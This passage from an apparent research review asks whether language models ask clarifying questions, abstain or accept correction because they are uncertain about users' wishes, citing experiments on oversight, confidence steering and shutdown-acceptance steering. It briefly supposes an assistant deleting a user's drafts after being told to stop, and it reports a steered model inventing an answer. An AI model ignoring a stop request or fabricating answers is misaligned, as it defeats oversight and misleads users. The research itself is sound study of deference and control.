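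The other experiment comes closer to separating the two. Poelitz and colleagues kept the instruction the same but replaced a set of pieces where only one matched with a set that had five close look-alikes. The error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats per step, and in most cases the models were no more likely to hold back. When look-alikes appeared, the models still favored one piece instead of dividing their belief among the candidates. On 38% of turns with images, the most probable piece changed, usually to one of the look-alikes, and the models were almost as confident in the new piece as in the old one.

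This result doesn't favour either explanation. Trained imitation predicts no change because the instruction was the same, while uncertainty-based deference predicts little change because the measured uncertainty was nearly the same. In one of the six combinations of model and format, GPT-5.5 with the pieces described in text, entropy rose slightly and placements fell by about 6 points per step. This pattern fits uncertainty-based deference, but one small effect among six combinations is weak evidence.

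The look-alikes are a safety problem whichever explanation is right. The model was wrong without being unsure, much like the assistant that had never considered client comments, so an incentive to ask when in doubt does nothing in these cases.

On unaltered turns with images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%. GPT-5.5, the newest model, asked much less often than GPT-5 but was also more accurate. GPT-5's questions with images were fairly well targeted, since it asked on 22% of the turns that the recorded Worker had got wrong and 11% of those the Worker had got right. When the pieces were given as text, GPT-5 asked more often but no longer targeted its questions reliably.

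Poelitz and colleagues also compared entropy with whether the model placed a piece at all. All three models were more uncertain on turns when they didn't place one, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. Entropy therefore accounts for 3% to 15% of the variation in whether a model acts (the squares of those correlations). The rest reflects other factors, or uncertainty that the elicited beliefs don't capture.

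### Whether people notice

The off-switch game assumes that the human's decision is evidence of what is good for her. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people could make useful decisions about the Worker's placements. They showed 210 people in the UK recorded turns from the puzzle and asked each person to take the Helper's role and choose whether to accept a placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The Worker had been right on about 36% of these turns.

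Each participant saw one version of the turns. Some saw only the Worker's original message, some saw the message and its board, and others saw the message with an accurate description of the chosen piece added. In a fourth version, the researchers also added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong placements, using their knowledge of the right answers. In the last version, they added the same expression wherever the Worker's entropy passed a threshold.

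The last column of the table is calculated from these results using the rules of the off-switch game. The calculation assumes that a correct placement is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and no placement 0, and that nothing is placed unless the person accepts.

| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Value of waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | −0.22 |
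| Message and description | 78.6% | 57.1% | −0.08 |
| Description, with doubts added by researchers | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.03 |
| Description, with doubts from the Worker's entropy | 60.1% | 50.2% | −0.10 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.04 |

When people had only the original message, they accepted right and wrong placements equally often, 78% of the time. Their approval therefore didn't help the Worker tell right placements from wrong ones, and the Worker would have done better to place nothing. Similar people became useful overseers when they could see the board. An overseer's competence therefore depends partly on what the assistant shows her, and her veto is almost worthless if the assistant reports only "I placed the pink piece."

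Doubts based on the Worker's own entropy didn't fix this. Some appeared on correct placements, and people's acceptance of those placements fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people who saw the doubts were not significantly better at telling correct placements from incorrect ones than people who saw the description alone. An assistant could therefore honestly report its uncertainty at every turn and still not help the person overseeing it.

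### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Outside puzzles too, models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't ask what it means. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 had more than one reasonable meaning, such as "Who played Annie?" When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were simply given the same questions to answer, at most about 5% of their replies included clarifying questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

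Su and Cardie describe this as knowing without showing, and suggest that training rewards direct answers. The results support a weaker claim, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their apparent awareness was a tendency to use that label. The prompt for the direct questions also asked for an answer, which a model could take as a reason not to ask for clarification. Still, the experiment shows that a researcher who measures a model's doubt in one conversation can't assume that the same doubt affects its behaviour in another.

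### Asking too much, too little or about the wrong thing

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, which scores whole conversations to measure whether a model's questions were worth asking, rather than how many it asked. Each conversation begins with an ambiguous request and a hidden intention. The model may question a simulated user for up to five turns before it answers. It scores 1 for finding the right intention, with deductions for every word it writes and for questions that don't help to separate the possible intentions.

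Regret is the gap between the model's score and that of a reference planner that is given the possible intentions and computes which questions to ask. Normalised regret is this gap divided by the planner's gain over the best immediate answer. If the planner scores 0.95, the best immediate answer scores 0.35, and the model scores 0.65, the model's regret is 0.30 and its normalised regret is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. Normalised regret is 0 when the model matches the planner and 1 when it only matches the best immediate answer.

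Ta and colleagues tested 13 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows some of the results for factual questions with a cooperative user.

| Model | Questions per conversation | Found the right intention | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 84% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 1.16 | 75% | 0.64 |
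| GPT-5 Mini | 1.18 | 77% | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 80% | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39% | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 4.08 | 74% | 8.75 |

K2-V2 asked about one question in every 500 conversations and usually guessed wrong. Llama 4 Scout succeeded as often as GPT-4.1, but it asked nearly twice as many questions, and its penalties for unhelpful questions and similar faults were more than six times as high. K2Think V2 kept asking questions almost until it ran out of turns, but its very high regret came mostly from its word count. It asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT-4.1, while its penalty for words was 40 times as high.

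GPT-4.1 did well on this task but almost never asked for clarification in the puzzle. A model's clarification rate evidently depends on the task and the prompt as much as on the model, so a single rate shouldn't be quoted as a fixed trait.

Ta and colleagues also varied the user. When the user contradicted herself, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.33 questions per conversation instead of 1.07, yet identified her intention correctly less often. This isn't a proper test of the prediction that a system should defer more to people who are better at expressing their interests, though it appears to contradict it. The model had no warning that the user was unreliable, and each confusing answer left uncertainty that another question might have resolved. In a proper test, researchers would tell the model at the start how reliable the user is.

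The most relevant results come from product searches, where the missing information is often what the shopper wants. Ta and colleagues tested three models on these searches and found a normalised regret of 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast. All three asked between two and three questions on average, but by this measure none did noticeably better than if it had recommended a product straight away.

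RegretBench can show that a model asks badly, but it doesn't measure the model's own doubt, so it can't show why the model asks. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing why, and it covers much newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude-5-Sonnet. Its tasks come in pairs. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment, and one member hasn't said which of two she prefers. In one version, the same apartment is best for the group either way, so the model should choose it. In the other, her answer would change the choice, so the model should ask. The model is missing the same kind of information in both versions, and only the value of getting it differs. Other pairs leave the group's objective unclear or set constraints that may be impossible to satisfy.

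GPT-6-Astra made the right kind of decision in 93% of 4,320 tasks. It was wrong in 14% of the tasks where it should have acted, but in less than 1% of those where it should have asked or proposed a change. Claude-5-Sonnet had the same bias, with error rates of 22% and 4%. Both tended to ask or propose a change when information was missing, even when that information couldn't affect the choice.

A model that has learned to ask when something is missing would be expected to make that mistake, and a value-of-information calculation would avoid it. But both models acted correctly in most of the tasks where asking was pointless, so the missing preference wasn't their only cue. The prompts also listed asking among the possible responses. Su and Cardie's models had no such list, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

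In a further experiment on a separate set of 540 pairs, Li and colleagues added a precise description of what each kind of response must contain. GPT-6-Astra's share of pairs with both decisions right rose from 77% to 98%, and the improvement was largest on the pairs about preferences. Measured clarification rates can therefore change with instructions about the form of the answer, even when the missing preferences stay the same.

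### Measuring uncertainty about values

Testing the theory requires a measure that isolates doubt about the person's wishes.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PROUR, that writes several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates which action would follow from each. PROUR then splits its total uncertainty about what to do into two parts. Disagreement between the interpretations counts as uncertainty about the user, and the uncertainty that remains within each interpretation counts as uncertainty about the world.

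A traveller who asks an airline's assistant for a "later" flight could mean later that day or the next day. If each reading points to one definite booking, the total uncertainty of 0.69 nats is all about what the traveller means, so PROUR asks the traveller. If both readings point to the same two flights, and only the airline's database shows which has seats, the 0.69 nats is all about seat availability, so PROUR checks the database.

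Its designers programmed that rule, as with REVOIR, so its questions are not evidence about ordinary assistants. But researchers could apply the same calculation to an ordinary assistant and see whether it asks more often when more of its uncertainty comes from the user. They would need many examples, because in an analysis of 19,022 steps from customer-service tasks in shops and airlines, only 10.9% involved information that had to come from the user. A study that compares only an agent's overall uncertainty with how often it asks would mostly measure doubt about facts. Even the 10.9% includes unclear requests as well as preferences.

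### Surveys of moral beliefs

An older line of research measured uncertainty about values directly, though not for this purpose. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions to choose between. About half had an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, while the rest did not, such as whether to tell a white lie. The researchers measured each model's uncertainty as entropy, calculated from how often it chose each action.

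In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) also put each scenario in six forms, varying the phrasing and the order of the actions. This catches a model that always picks the first option, which would otherwise look very certain. Most models chose the sensible action in the clear cases and split their choices about evenly in the ambiguous ones. But four large commercial models, all trained extensively on human preferences, gave firm and similar answers in the ambiguous cases too.

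This survey covers what a model would do, whereas the theory concerns what the model thinks a particular person wants. Even a perfect version would therefore not measure the uncertainty about values that matters for deference. A model might always refuse to tell a white lie and still be quite unsure whether its user would tell one. The survey also required models to reply with only one of the options, so they could not ask for more information or leave the decision to someone else.

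The models in that survey are long out of date, but later studies have used its methods. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied the entropy measure to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3, repeating each scenario six times. All four were mostly consistent, and o3 varied the most. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added details to ambiguous dilemmas and found that most of 22 models shifted significantly towards breaking the rule at stake. A model can therefore give the same answer six times and still change it when the story changes slightly, which means that agreement among samples may greatly overstate how settled its view is.

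It also matters whether models recognise that people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models' judgments of 1,618 real dilemmas with people's. The models matched people well where people largely agreed, and much less well as disagreement grew. This is a problem for deference, because an assistant has most to learn from asking its user when people's values differ.

### Giving models a way out

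Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, given details such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They first added the option of flipping a coin instead of choosing. People used it fairly often across the scenarios, but the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people.

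They then replaced the coin with other options, including "I need more information". The models rarely chose those either. This is the closest thing to a test of whether a model will ask when it faces a hard choice between values, and these older models almost never did. The test is imperfect because a model could choose "I need more information" to get facts about the patients' health, and because there was no particular person whose wishes the model was supposed to serve.

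Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen the coin. Before training, none of the models ever expressed indecision. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. The models had learned to express indecision but not to predict when people would be undecided. Someone who only counted indecisive answers would have concluded that the models had become more humanlike in their uncertainty.

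### Handing over decisions about what people want

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) provides the closest published link between uncertainty about people's choices and deference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or which of two films a particular person rated higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a human. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this kind of handover from a clarifying question, after which the agent still makes the decision.

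If a handover carries a penalty of c and a wrong action carries a penalty of w, acting on a prediction that has probability p of being right carries an average penalty of (1 − p)w. The best rule is for the model to hand over when that is more than c, which happens when p is below 1 − c/w. If the penalty for a mistake is four times the penalty for a handover, the model should hand over when p is below 75%.

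DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told each model in the prompt how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. Every model handed over fewer decisions as the stated accuracy rose. But the accuracy at which a model handed over half its decisions ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B to 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same company.

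The models also responded to how bad a wrong answer would be, though not reliably. When the prompt said that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a handover, GPT-5-mini decided correctly whether to hand over 76% of the time, up from 65%, and 87% of the time when it also reasoned at greater length. Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved until it could reason step by step.

These are two of the signatures that the theory predicts, and the film task, which seven of the eight models did, concerns a real person's preferences. But the doubt came from a percentage in the prompt, so a model could follow a learned rule such as "hand over when the number is low" without being uncertain itself. The researchers also ran a version without the percentage and inferred each model's opinion of its own accuracy from how often it handed over. By this estimate, the models were overconfident in 66% of cases. However,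 the estimate can't be used to explain the handovers because it was derived from them.

Six of the models also did a task based on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. They handed over between 68% and 100% of these decisions, and including the statistical rule in the prompt made little difference for most of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju see this as appropriate uncertainty about ethical dilemmas. Qwen3.5-9B's results suggest another cause. It predicted people's choices correctly 61% of the time, which is above its usual 56% threshold, so it should have handed over fewer than half of the dilemmas, but it handed over 68%. It may have been uncertain in a way that predictive accuracy doesn't measure, but it may equally have learned to leave questions of life and death to humans, however sure it is of the answer.

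Nobody appears to have separately measured a model's uncertainty about a person's values, for example by asking what it believes, and checked whether that uncertainty predicts when the model asks the person or defers to her. Researchers could adapt the film task to do this by removing the percentage, asking the model in a separate conversation how likely the person is to prefer each film, and then letting it choose a film, ask her a question or leave the choice to her. They could make her past ratings more or less consistent while keeping the request the same. They should also include pairs where she would be equally happy with either film, since the theory predicts that the model won't ask about those.

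Even if the model's questions tracked its elicited belief, trained imitation could still explain them, because inconsistent ratings in the prompt are a visible cue. To rule that out, an experiment would have to change the model's confidence without changing the prompt.

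## Experiments that change a model's internal confidence

Suppose a user asks a language model who won an obscure award in 2010. The question looks hard, which may lower the model's confidence. Training may also have taught the model to hold back on questions that look like this one. The model would then hold back more often when its confidence is low, even if neither affected the other.

In tests on factual questions, researchers have changed open models' confidence by editing their internal activity while keeping each question the same.

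### Reading and editing a network's activity

Each layer of a language model represents every word in a prompt as a list of numbers, called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each represents a word with 2,560 numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the question is ambiguous. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If the probe does well on new questions, the layer the numbers came from contains the information. The model may still not use it, as with the Minecraft assistant that learned to predict the building plan and then built less of the house.

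Activation steering tests whether a model's internal confidence affects its behaviour. The researcher takes the model's average activations on one kind of prompt and subtracts its average activations on another kind to get a vector v. While the model works on a new prompt, the researcher adds αv to its activations, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. The prompt stays the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the vector. But v contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of prompts, so calling it a "confidence vector" is a hypothesis about which of those differences matters.

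### Answering or abstaining

The most thorough experiment of this kind is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026). They first required the model to answer 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. The model didn't yet have the option to abstain, so that option couldn't have influenced its confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

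GPT-4o then received the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. A 10-percentage-point rise in its earlier confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

Kumaran and colleagues then checked whether features of the questions themselves could explain this. They measured difficulty by having GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in different positions and recording how often it was right. They represented wording using a separate language model that gives similar sentences similar numbers, and kept the ten main dimensions of variation. They also measured how closely Wikipedia summaries matched each question. In a regression that included confidence and all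 these measures, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor, and difficulty had no significant effect. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, also abstained more when it was less confident, though difficulty still had an effect.

These controls weaken the pattern-matching explanation but don't eliminate it. The ten dimensions captured only 23% of the variation in the sentence model's numbers, so the controls could have missed a cue in the other 77%. The full regression also fitted the data only modestly. Its pseudo-R² was 0.14, where 0 means the regression fits no better than assuming the same chance of abstaining for every question.

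Steering avoids the problem because each question serves as its own control. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 500 questions and added a vector for high or low confidence as it was about to answer. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions at the strongest low-confidence setting, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 53.7% at the strongest high-confidence setting, as one would expect if the vector was pushing Gemma to answer questions it would otherwise have abstained on.

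Probes on Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before the possible answers appeared, explained almost none of the variation in its confidence, while probes just before it answered explained 58%. Gemma's confidence therefore depended on how it processed the options, and not just on how the question looked. This also counts against the idea that the vector merely gave Gemma the impression of a hard question.

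Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence measured at the start of the experiment still predicted when they would abstain. GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and picked the one that worked best. So even a model that can use its confidence to decide when to abstain may need the right wording to do so.

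### What the vector changed

The steering result shows that something inside Gemma controls whether it abstains, even when the wording is fixed, but it is less clear that this is confidence in the answer.

To build the vector, Kumaran and colleagues compared 25 trials in which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 in which it only slightly preferred it. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector doesn't simply reflect whether an answer was right. Gemma's average confidence in its answer was 64% in the first group and 29% in the second, but the probability it gave to abstaining also differed, at 12% and 27%. The vector may therefore push Gemma directly towards abstaining as well as changing its confidence.

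The researchers tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through each intermediate step. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. Controlling for difficulty made little difference.

They conclude that confidence explains most of the abstentions, but the analysis is close to circular. Gemma always gave the response with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The shift in confidence that supposedly explains the abstentions is a change in the gap between those same two probabilities. A confidence estimate made without the abstain option would have been a better intermediate variable.

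### Confidence or readiness to commit

Dharshan Kumaran, who led that work, examined a related problem a few months later in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). Eight models answered questions and rated their own confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or replied "I don't know".

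The models' stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether they were right. The AUROC for the decision was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. Confidence calculated from the answers' probabilities predicted both about equally well.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of being right. If a model commits whenever its confidence is above 70%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, yet some of the answers it commits to will be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). This supports Kumaran's interpretation if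 the answer probabilities capture most of what the model can tell about its own correctness.

Probes gave similar results. Immediately after Gemma 4 31B answered, before anyone mentioned abstaining, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to answer probability also changed how often Gemma abstained.

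This complicates experiments that measure a model's doubt by asking about it, including the film experiment proposed earlier. If the model's reply partly reflects how ready it already is to act, the reply will predict its behaviour without causing it.

A readiness signal would be compatible with the theory, because the robot's incentive to wait in the off-switch game is also a kind of readiness, calculated from its doubt, the stakes and the person's reliability. The theory depends on whether doubt about the person's wishes affects the signal, and the experiments with factual questions can't show that.

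### Signals of ambiguity

Ambiguous questions more closely resemble the situation of an assistant that has to ask what its user wants. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell ambiguous questions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", from clarified versions, such as the same question with "in Russia" added. The probes were right 91% to 97% of the time. The researchers call the individual numbers in a layer neurons, and most of the signal came from only one neuron in each of two models and three in another.

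They then steered those neurons in one direction on 500 ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly, and in the opposite direction on 500 that it had not answered directly. The table gives the results for one of their two question sets.

| Model | Neurons steered | Held back after steering | Held back after steering the whole layer | Answered directly after reverse steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
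| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0% | 68.8% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2% | 53.6% | 18.4% |

Changing just three numbers out of thousands made Llama either ask for clarification or refuse to answer on half of these questions. The theory of uncertainty-based deference predicts that a model will ask for clarification, whereas refusing gets the model no information. The clarified questions also contained extra details such as places and dates, so the neurons may partly detect missing details rather than doubt about the meaning.

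Steering can also produce doubt where there is no reason for any. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of a question about the birth year of the "current Dalai Lama", which the model normally treats as clear. Adding an ambiguity vector makes the model call the phrase slightly ambiguous, on the grounds that different people have held the title. The example doesn't show that the model would then ask for clarification.

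### One direction or several

If one internal direction controlled every kind of holding back, raising a model's doubt about its user would be hard to distinguish from making it generally timid. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for not answering. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant phrase:

- Ambiguity: "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" against the same question about "the 2006 film".
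- Missing knowledge: a question about who wrote an invented novel, against one about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- Conflict with human values: a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, against one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

They computed a direction for each from 64 pairs and steered Qwen3-4B with it. All three directions changed how often the model held back, while random directions of the same size had no clear effect. In one example, the model had confidently given a date for a bill concerning the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked the user which bill they meant.

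The directions overlap but are mostly distinct. Cosine similarity measures the overlap and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and human values, and 0.09 between ambiguity and human values. The similarity between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably real, but even at 0.19 the shared part makes up less than 4% of a direction's squared length.

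Even a small overlap between the directions can matter. Weakening the human-values direction made the model invent an actress for a film character it had previously said it didn't recall. Weakening the ambiguity direction made it answer more questions about invented things but had hardly any effect on its refusal of harmful requests. By contrast, Itai and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Son and others in which refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety shared a dominant common component. The results may differ because of the models used and how carefully researchers matched the prompts.

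None of these directions represents value uncertainty. "Human values" here refers to refusing harmful requests, which the model can be quite certain it should do. The ambiguity direction comes closer, but it still concerns reference, such as which *Casino Royale* someone means.

### When the prompt blocks the signal

A steering experiment can also fail when the signal is present. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) showed models short videos of physical events, some with the outcome hidden, for example behind a wall. Probes of a model's activations could often detect that the outcome was impossible to determine, even for videos where the model had confidently invented an outcome. This resembles Su and Cardie's finding that models recognise ambiguous questions without asking about them, but here the evidence comes from inside the network.

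The researchers then steered the models towards "cannot be determined" on videos whose outcome was visible. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised abstention from 0% to only 1% under an ordinary prompt. When they told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the same vectors raised abstention from 11% to 54%. In LLaVA-Video-7B, abstention reached about 50% under either prompt.

If adding doubt to a model like Qwen3-VL-8B produces no questions, the prompt could be stopping the doubt from having any effect, so the result does not show that doubt plays no part. Experiments on deference should therefore include both an ordinary prompt and one that clearly permits questions.

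### Whether steering recreates a natural state

A steering vector that makes a model ask its user more questions could work by creating the doubt that normally leads the model to ask, or by forcing the same output in a way that never happens in ordinary use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows that steering can do one without the other.

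The researchers began with a case where an edit did change what the model was working from. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed part of that state inside the network and left the written text alone. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same kind. The result also varied with the next move, as if they had changed a running total from 7 to 9, so that "add 3" gave 12 and "double it" gave 18.

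Ordinary steering didn't behave like this. Shih and colleagues used it to make Llama translate from English to Spanish and Qwen turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, after prompts with scrambled examples. It worked, but the vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural difference between the model's activations on correct and scrambled prompts. Vectors of the natural size had almost no effect, and neither did copying in the model's own activations from a correct prompt at the same layer.

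The researchers had chosen these two settings because steering worked well there, and the natural state could be spread over several layers. The result is a reason for caution about what steering can prove, but it doesn't show that all steering is artificial. Kumaran and colleagues used vectors at most 6% as large as Gemma's overall activations, but these could still be larger than the natural difference between Gemma's confident and unconfident states, which is the relevant comparison.

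### From factual answers to a person's wishes

The experiments give good evidence that changing a model's internal state, with the prompt fixed, can change whether it answers a factual question. Supporting the theory of deference would take the same kind of causal evidence, but about whether a model defers to people.

A model that abstains on a question about an award is uncertain whether its own answer is right. No person's wishes are involved, and the model has no human decision to accept or override. The instructed-threshold experiment comes slightly closer, because abstaining meant asking an "oracle" model that knew the answer for advice. But the oracle never replied, and its advice would have been about facts. An assistant could abstain sensibly on every factual question and still delete a user's drafts after she told it to stop.

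Other researchers have directly steered models' acceptance of shutdown or correction. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) pushes a very small model towards accepting shutdown in simulated scenarios, and *OPIUM* (2026) does something similar with corrigibility, using pairs of answers that accept or resist correction. These methods might be useful for safety, but they can't test the theory because they steer the behaviour it is meant to explain.

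### An experiment on doubt about the user

An experiment to test this explanation of deference would change a model's uncertainty about what its user wants and measure whether the model defers. The hardest part is finding a signal that represents only this uncertainty.

A researcher could start with records of fictional users' past choices, some of which point clearly to the next choice and some of which don't. The model would predict each user's next choice, and the researcher would look for activity that tracks how evenly the model divides its probability between the options. The model would have no option to ask or abstain, so this activity couldn't simply reflect a readiness to hold back. Itai and colleagues found that ambiguous and clear questions were harder to tell apart in a model's activations than harmful and harmless requests, so a signal for doubt about preferences may be faint.

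Before steering with the signal, researchers would need to check it in several ways. It should predict the model's doubt about what new users want and about new kinds of choice, such as choices between films as well as files, and it should fall when a user states her preference. It should hardly change when the model is unsure whether a backup exists, which of two folders she means, or whose instructions take priority. If the signal overlaps with directions for abstaining or accepting shutdown, researchers should subtract the shared part, as Kumaran did with answer probability, and test whether what remains still has an effect.

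The main experiment would keep every word of the conversation the same and raise or lower the signal by about as much as it varies naturally. The researcher would record how many questions the model asks and what they are about, whether a correction about one file changes how the model treats similar files, and whether it obeys a request to stop.

| Intervention | Doubt about the user causes deference | The vector makes the model timid in general | A fixed rule makes the model obey "stop" |
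|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the signal | More questions about her wishes, and more weight on her corrections | More hesitation everywhere, including on factual questions | No change in obedience |
| Raise it after saying that her answers are random | Little or no change | As much hesitation as before | No change in obedience |
| Lower it before she types "stop" | Less obedience, if the model was near its switching point | Possibly less obedience | No change in obedience |
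| Raise doubt about facts instead | More checking of files and records | More hesitation everywhere | No change in obedience |

The row about random answers matters most, because a vector that only made the model ask more would work just as well with a user whose answers carried no information.

The test that Shih and colleagues used can also be adapted to study doubt. Suppose a researcher raises the model's doubt about whether the user wants to keep drafts with client comments. If the user then says "delete the old drafts", the model should ask about the commented ones. It should proceed without asking if the user says "delete the old drafts, but keep any with comments", which settles the question, or requests only a list of the drafts, which doesn't depend on the answer. If the model asks after all three requests, the intervention is making it ask questions in general rather than making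 it doubt what the user wants done with commented drafts.

Lowering the signal is likely to reveal more about stop requests than raising it. An assistant that already obeys every "stop" can't become more obedient, just as Itai and colleagues couldn't increase refusals in a model that already refused every harmful request. The result also depends on how confident the model is to begin with. In the earlier two-outcome example, the agent stops when the user objects unless it is more than 90% sure of its plan, so raising its confidence from 50% to 60% wouldn't change its behavior, even if the theory were correct.

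Some models partly undo steering as they write. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies cases where a steered model stops and restarts its answer. In an experiment that steers a model's confidence, this correction could make it look as if the model's uncertainty doesn't affect its behavior, so researchers should check the transcripts for restarts.

The experiment requires access to a model's internal activity, which the companies with the strongest models don't give to most outsiders. Researchers without that access could edit the model's written reasoning instead. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) inserts confidence ratings of 10%, 50% or 95% into the reasoning of four models where they make a mistake. It finds that the models respond to the inserted ratings, even though the ratings they produce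 themselves rarely reflect their errors. But an inserted "10%" is a visible cue, like the percentages in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's prompts.

Lowering a model's uncertainty about what people want might well affect asking and stopping differently. If the model asked fewer questions but was just as willing to stop, its questions would come from uncertainty, while its willingness to stop would come from something else, most likely a rule it learned in training.

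## How training produces clarifying questions

When a current assistant asks "Shall I delete the old drafts?", the question alone is almost no evidence that the assistant is unsure what the user wants, because it could also come from trained imitation. The assistant's training history can't settle which explanation is right, but some kinds of training encourage a model much more than others to base its questions on its own uncertainty.

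### Text, demonstrations and ratings

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including forum threads and support chats with many replies like "Which version are you using?" The people who wrote those replies were usually unsure about something, but to predict such replies, the model only has to learn where they tend to appear.

Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are example conversations with the kind of reply they want. This can change its behaviour quickly. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small open models on dialogues about company accounts, in which a user might ask for net sales without giving a year. Before training, Llama asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen on 5%. Afterwards they asked on 68% and 71%, and still answered about 99% of the clear questions directly.

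In a further experiment, Su and Healey added three artificial turns to each training dialogue and varied the share of clarifying turns among them from 10% to 90%. Both models still asked questions on 70% to 80% of the ambiguous turns, with no clear trend, so they weren't simply copying how often their examples contained a question. They had evidently learned something about which turns call for a question, although the cue could be as simple as a sentence that names no year.

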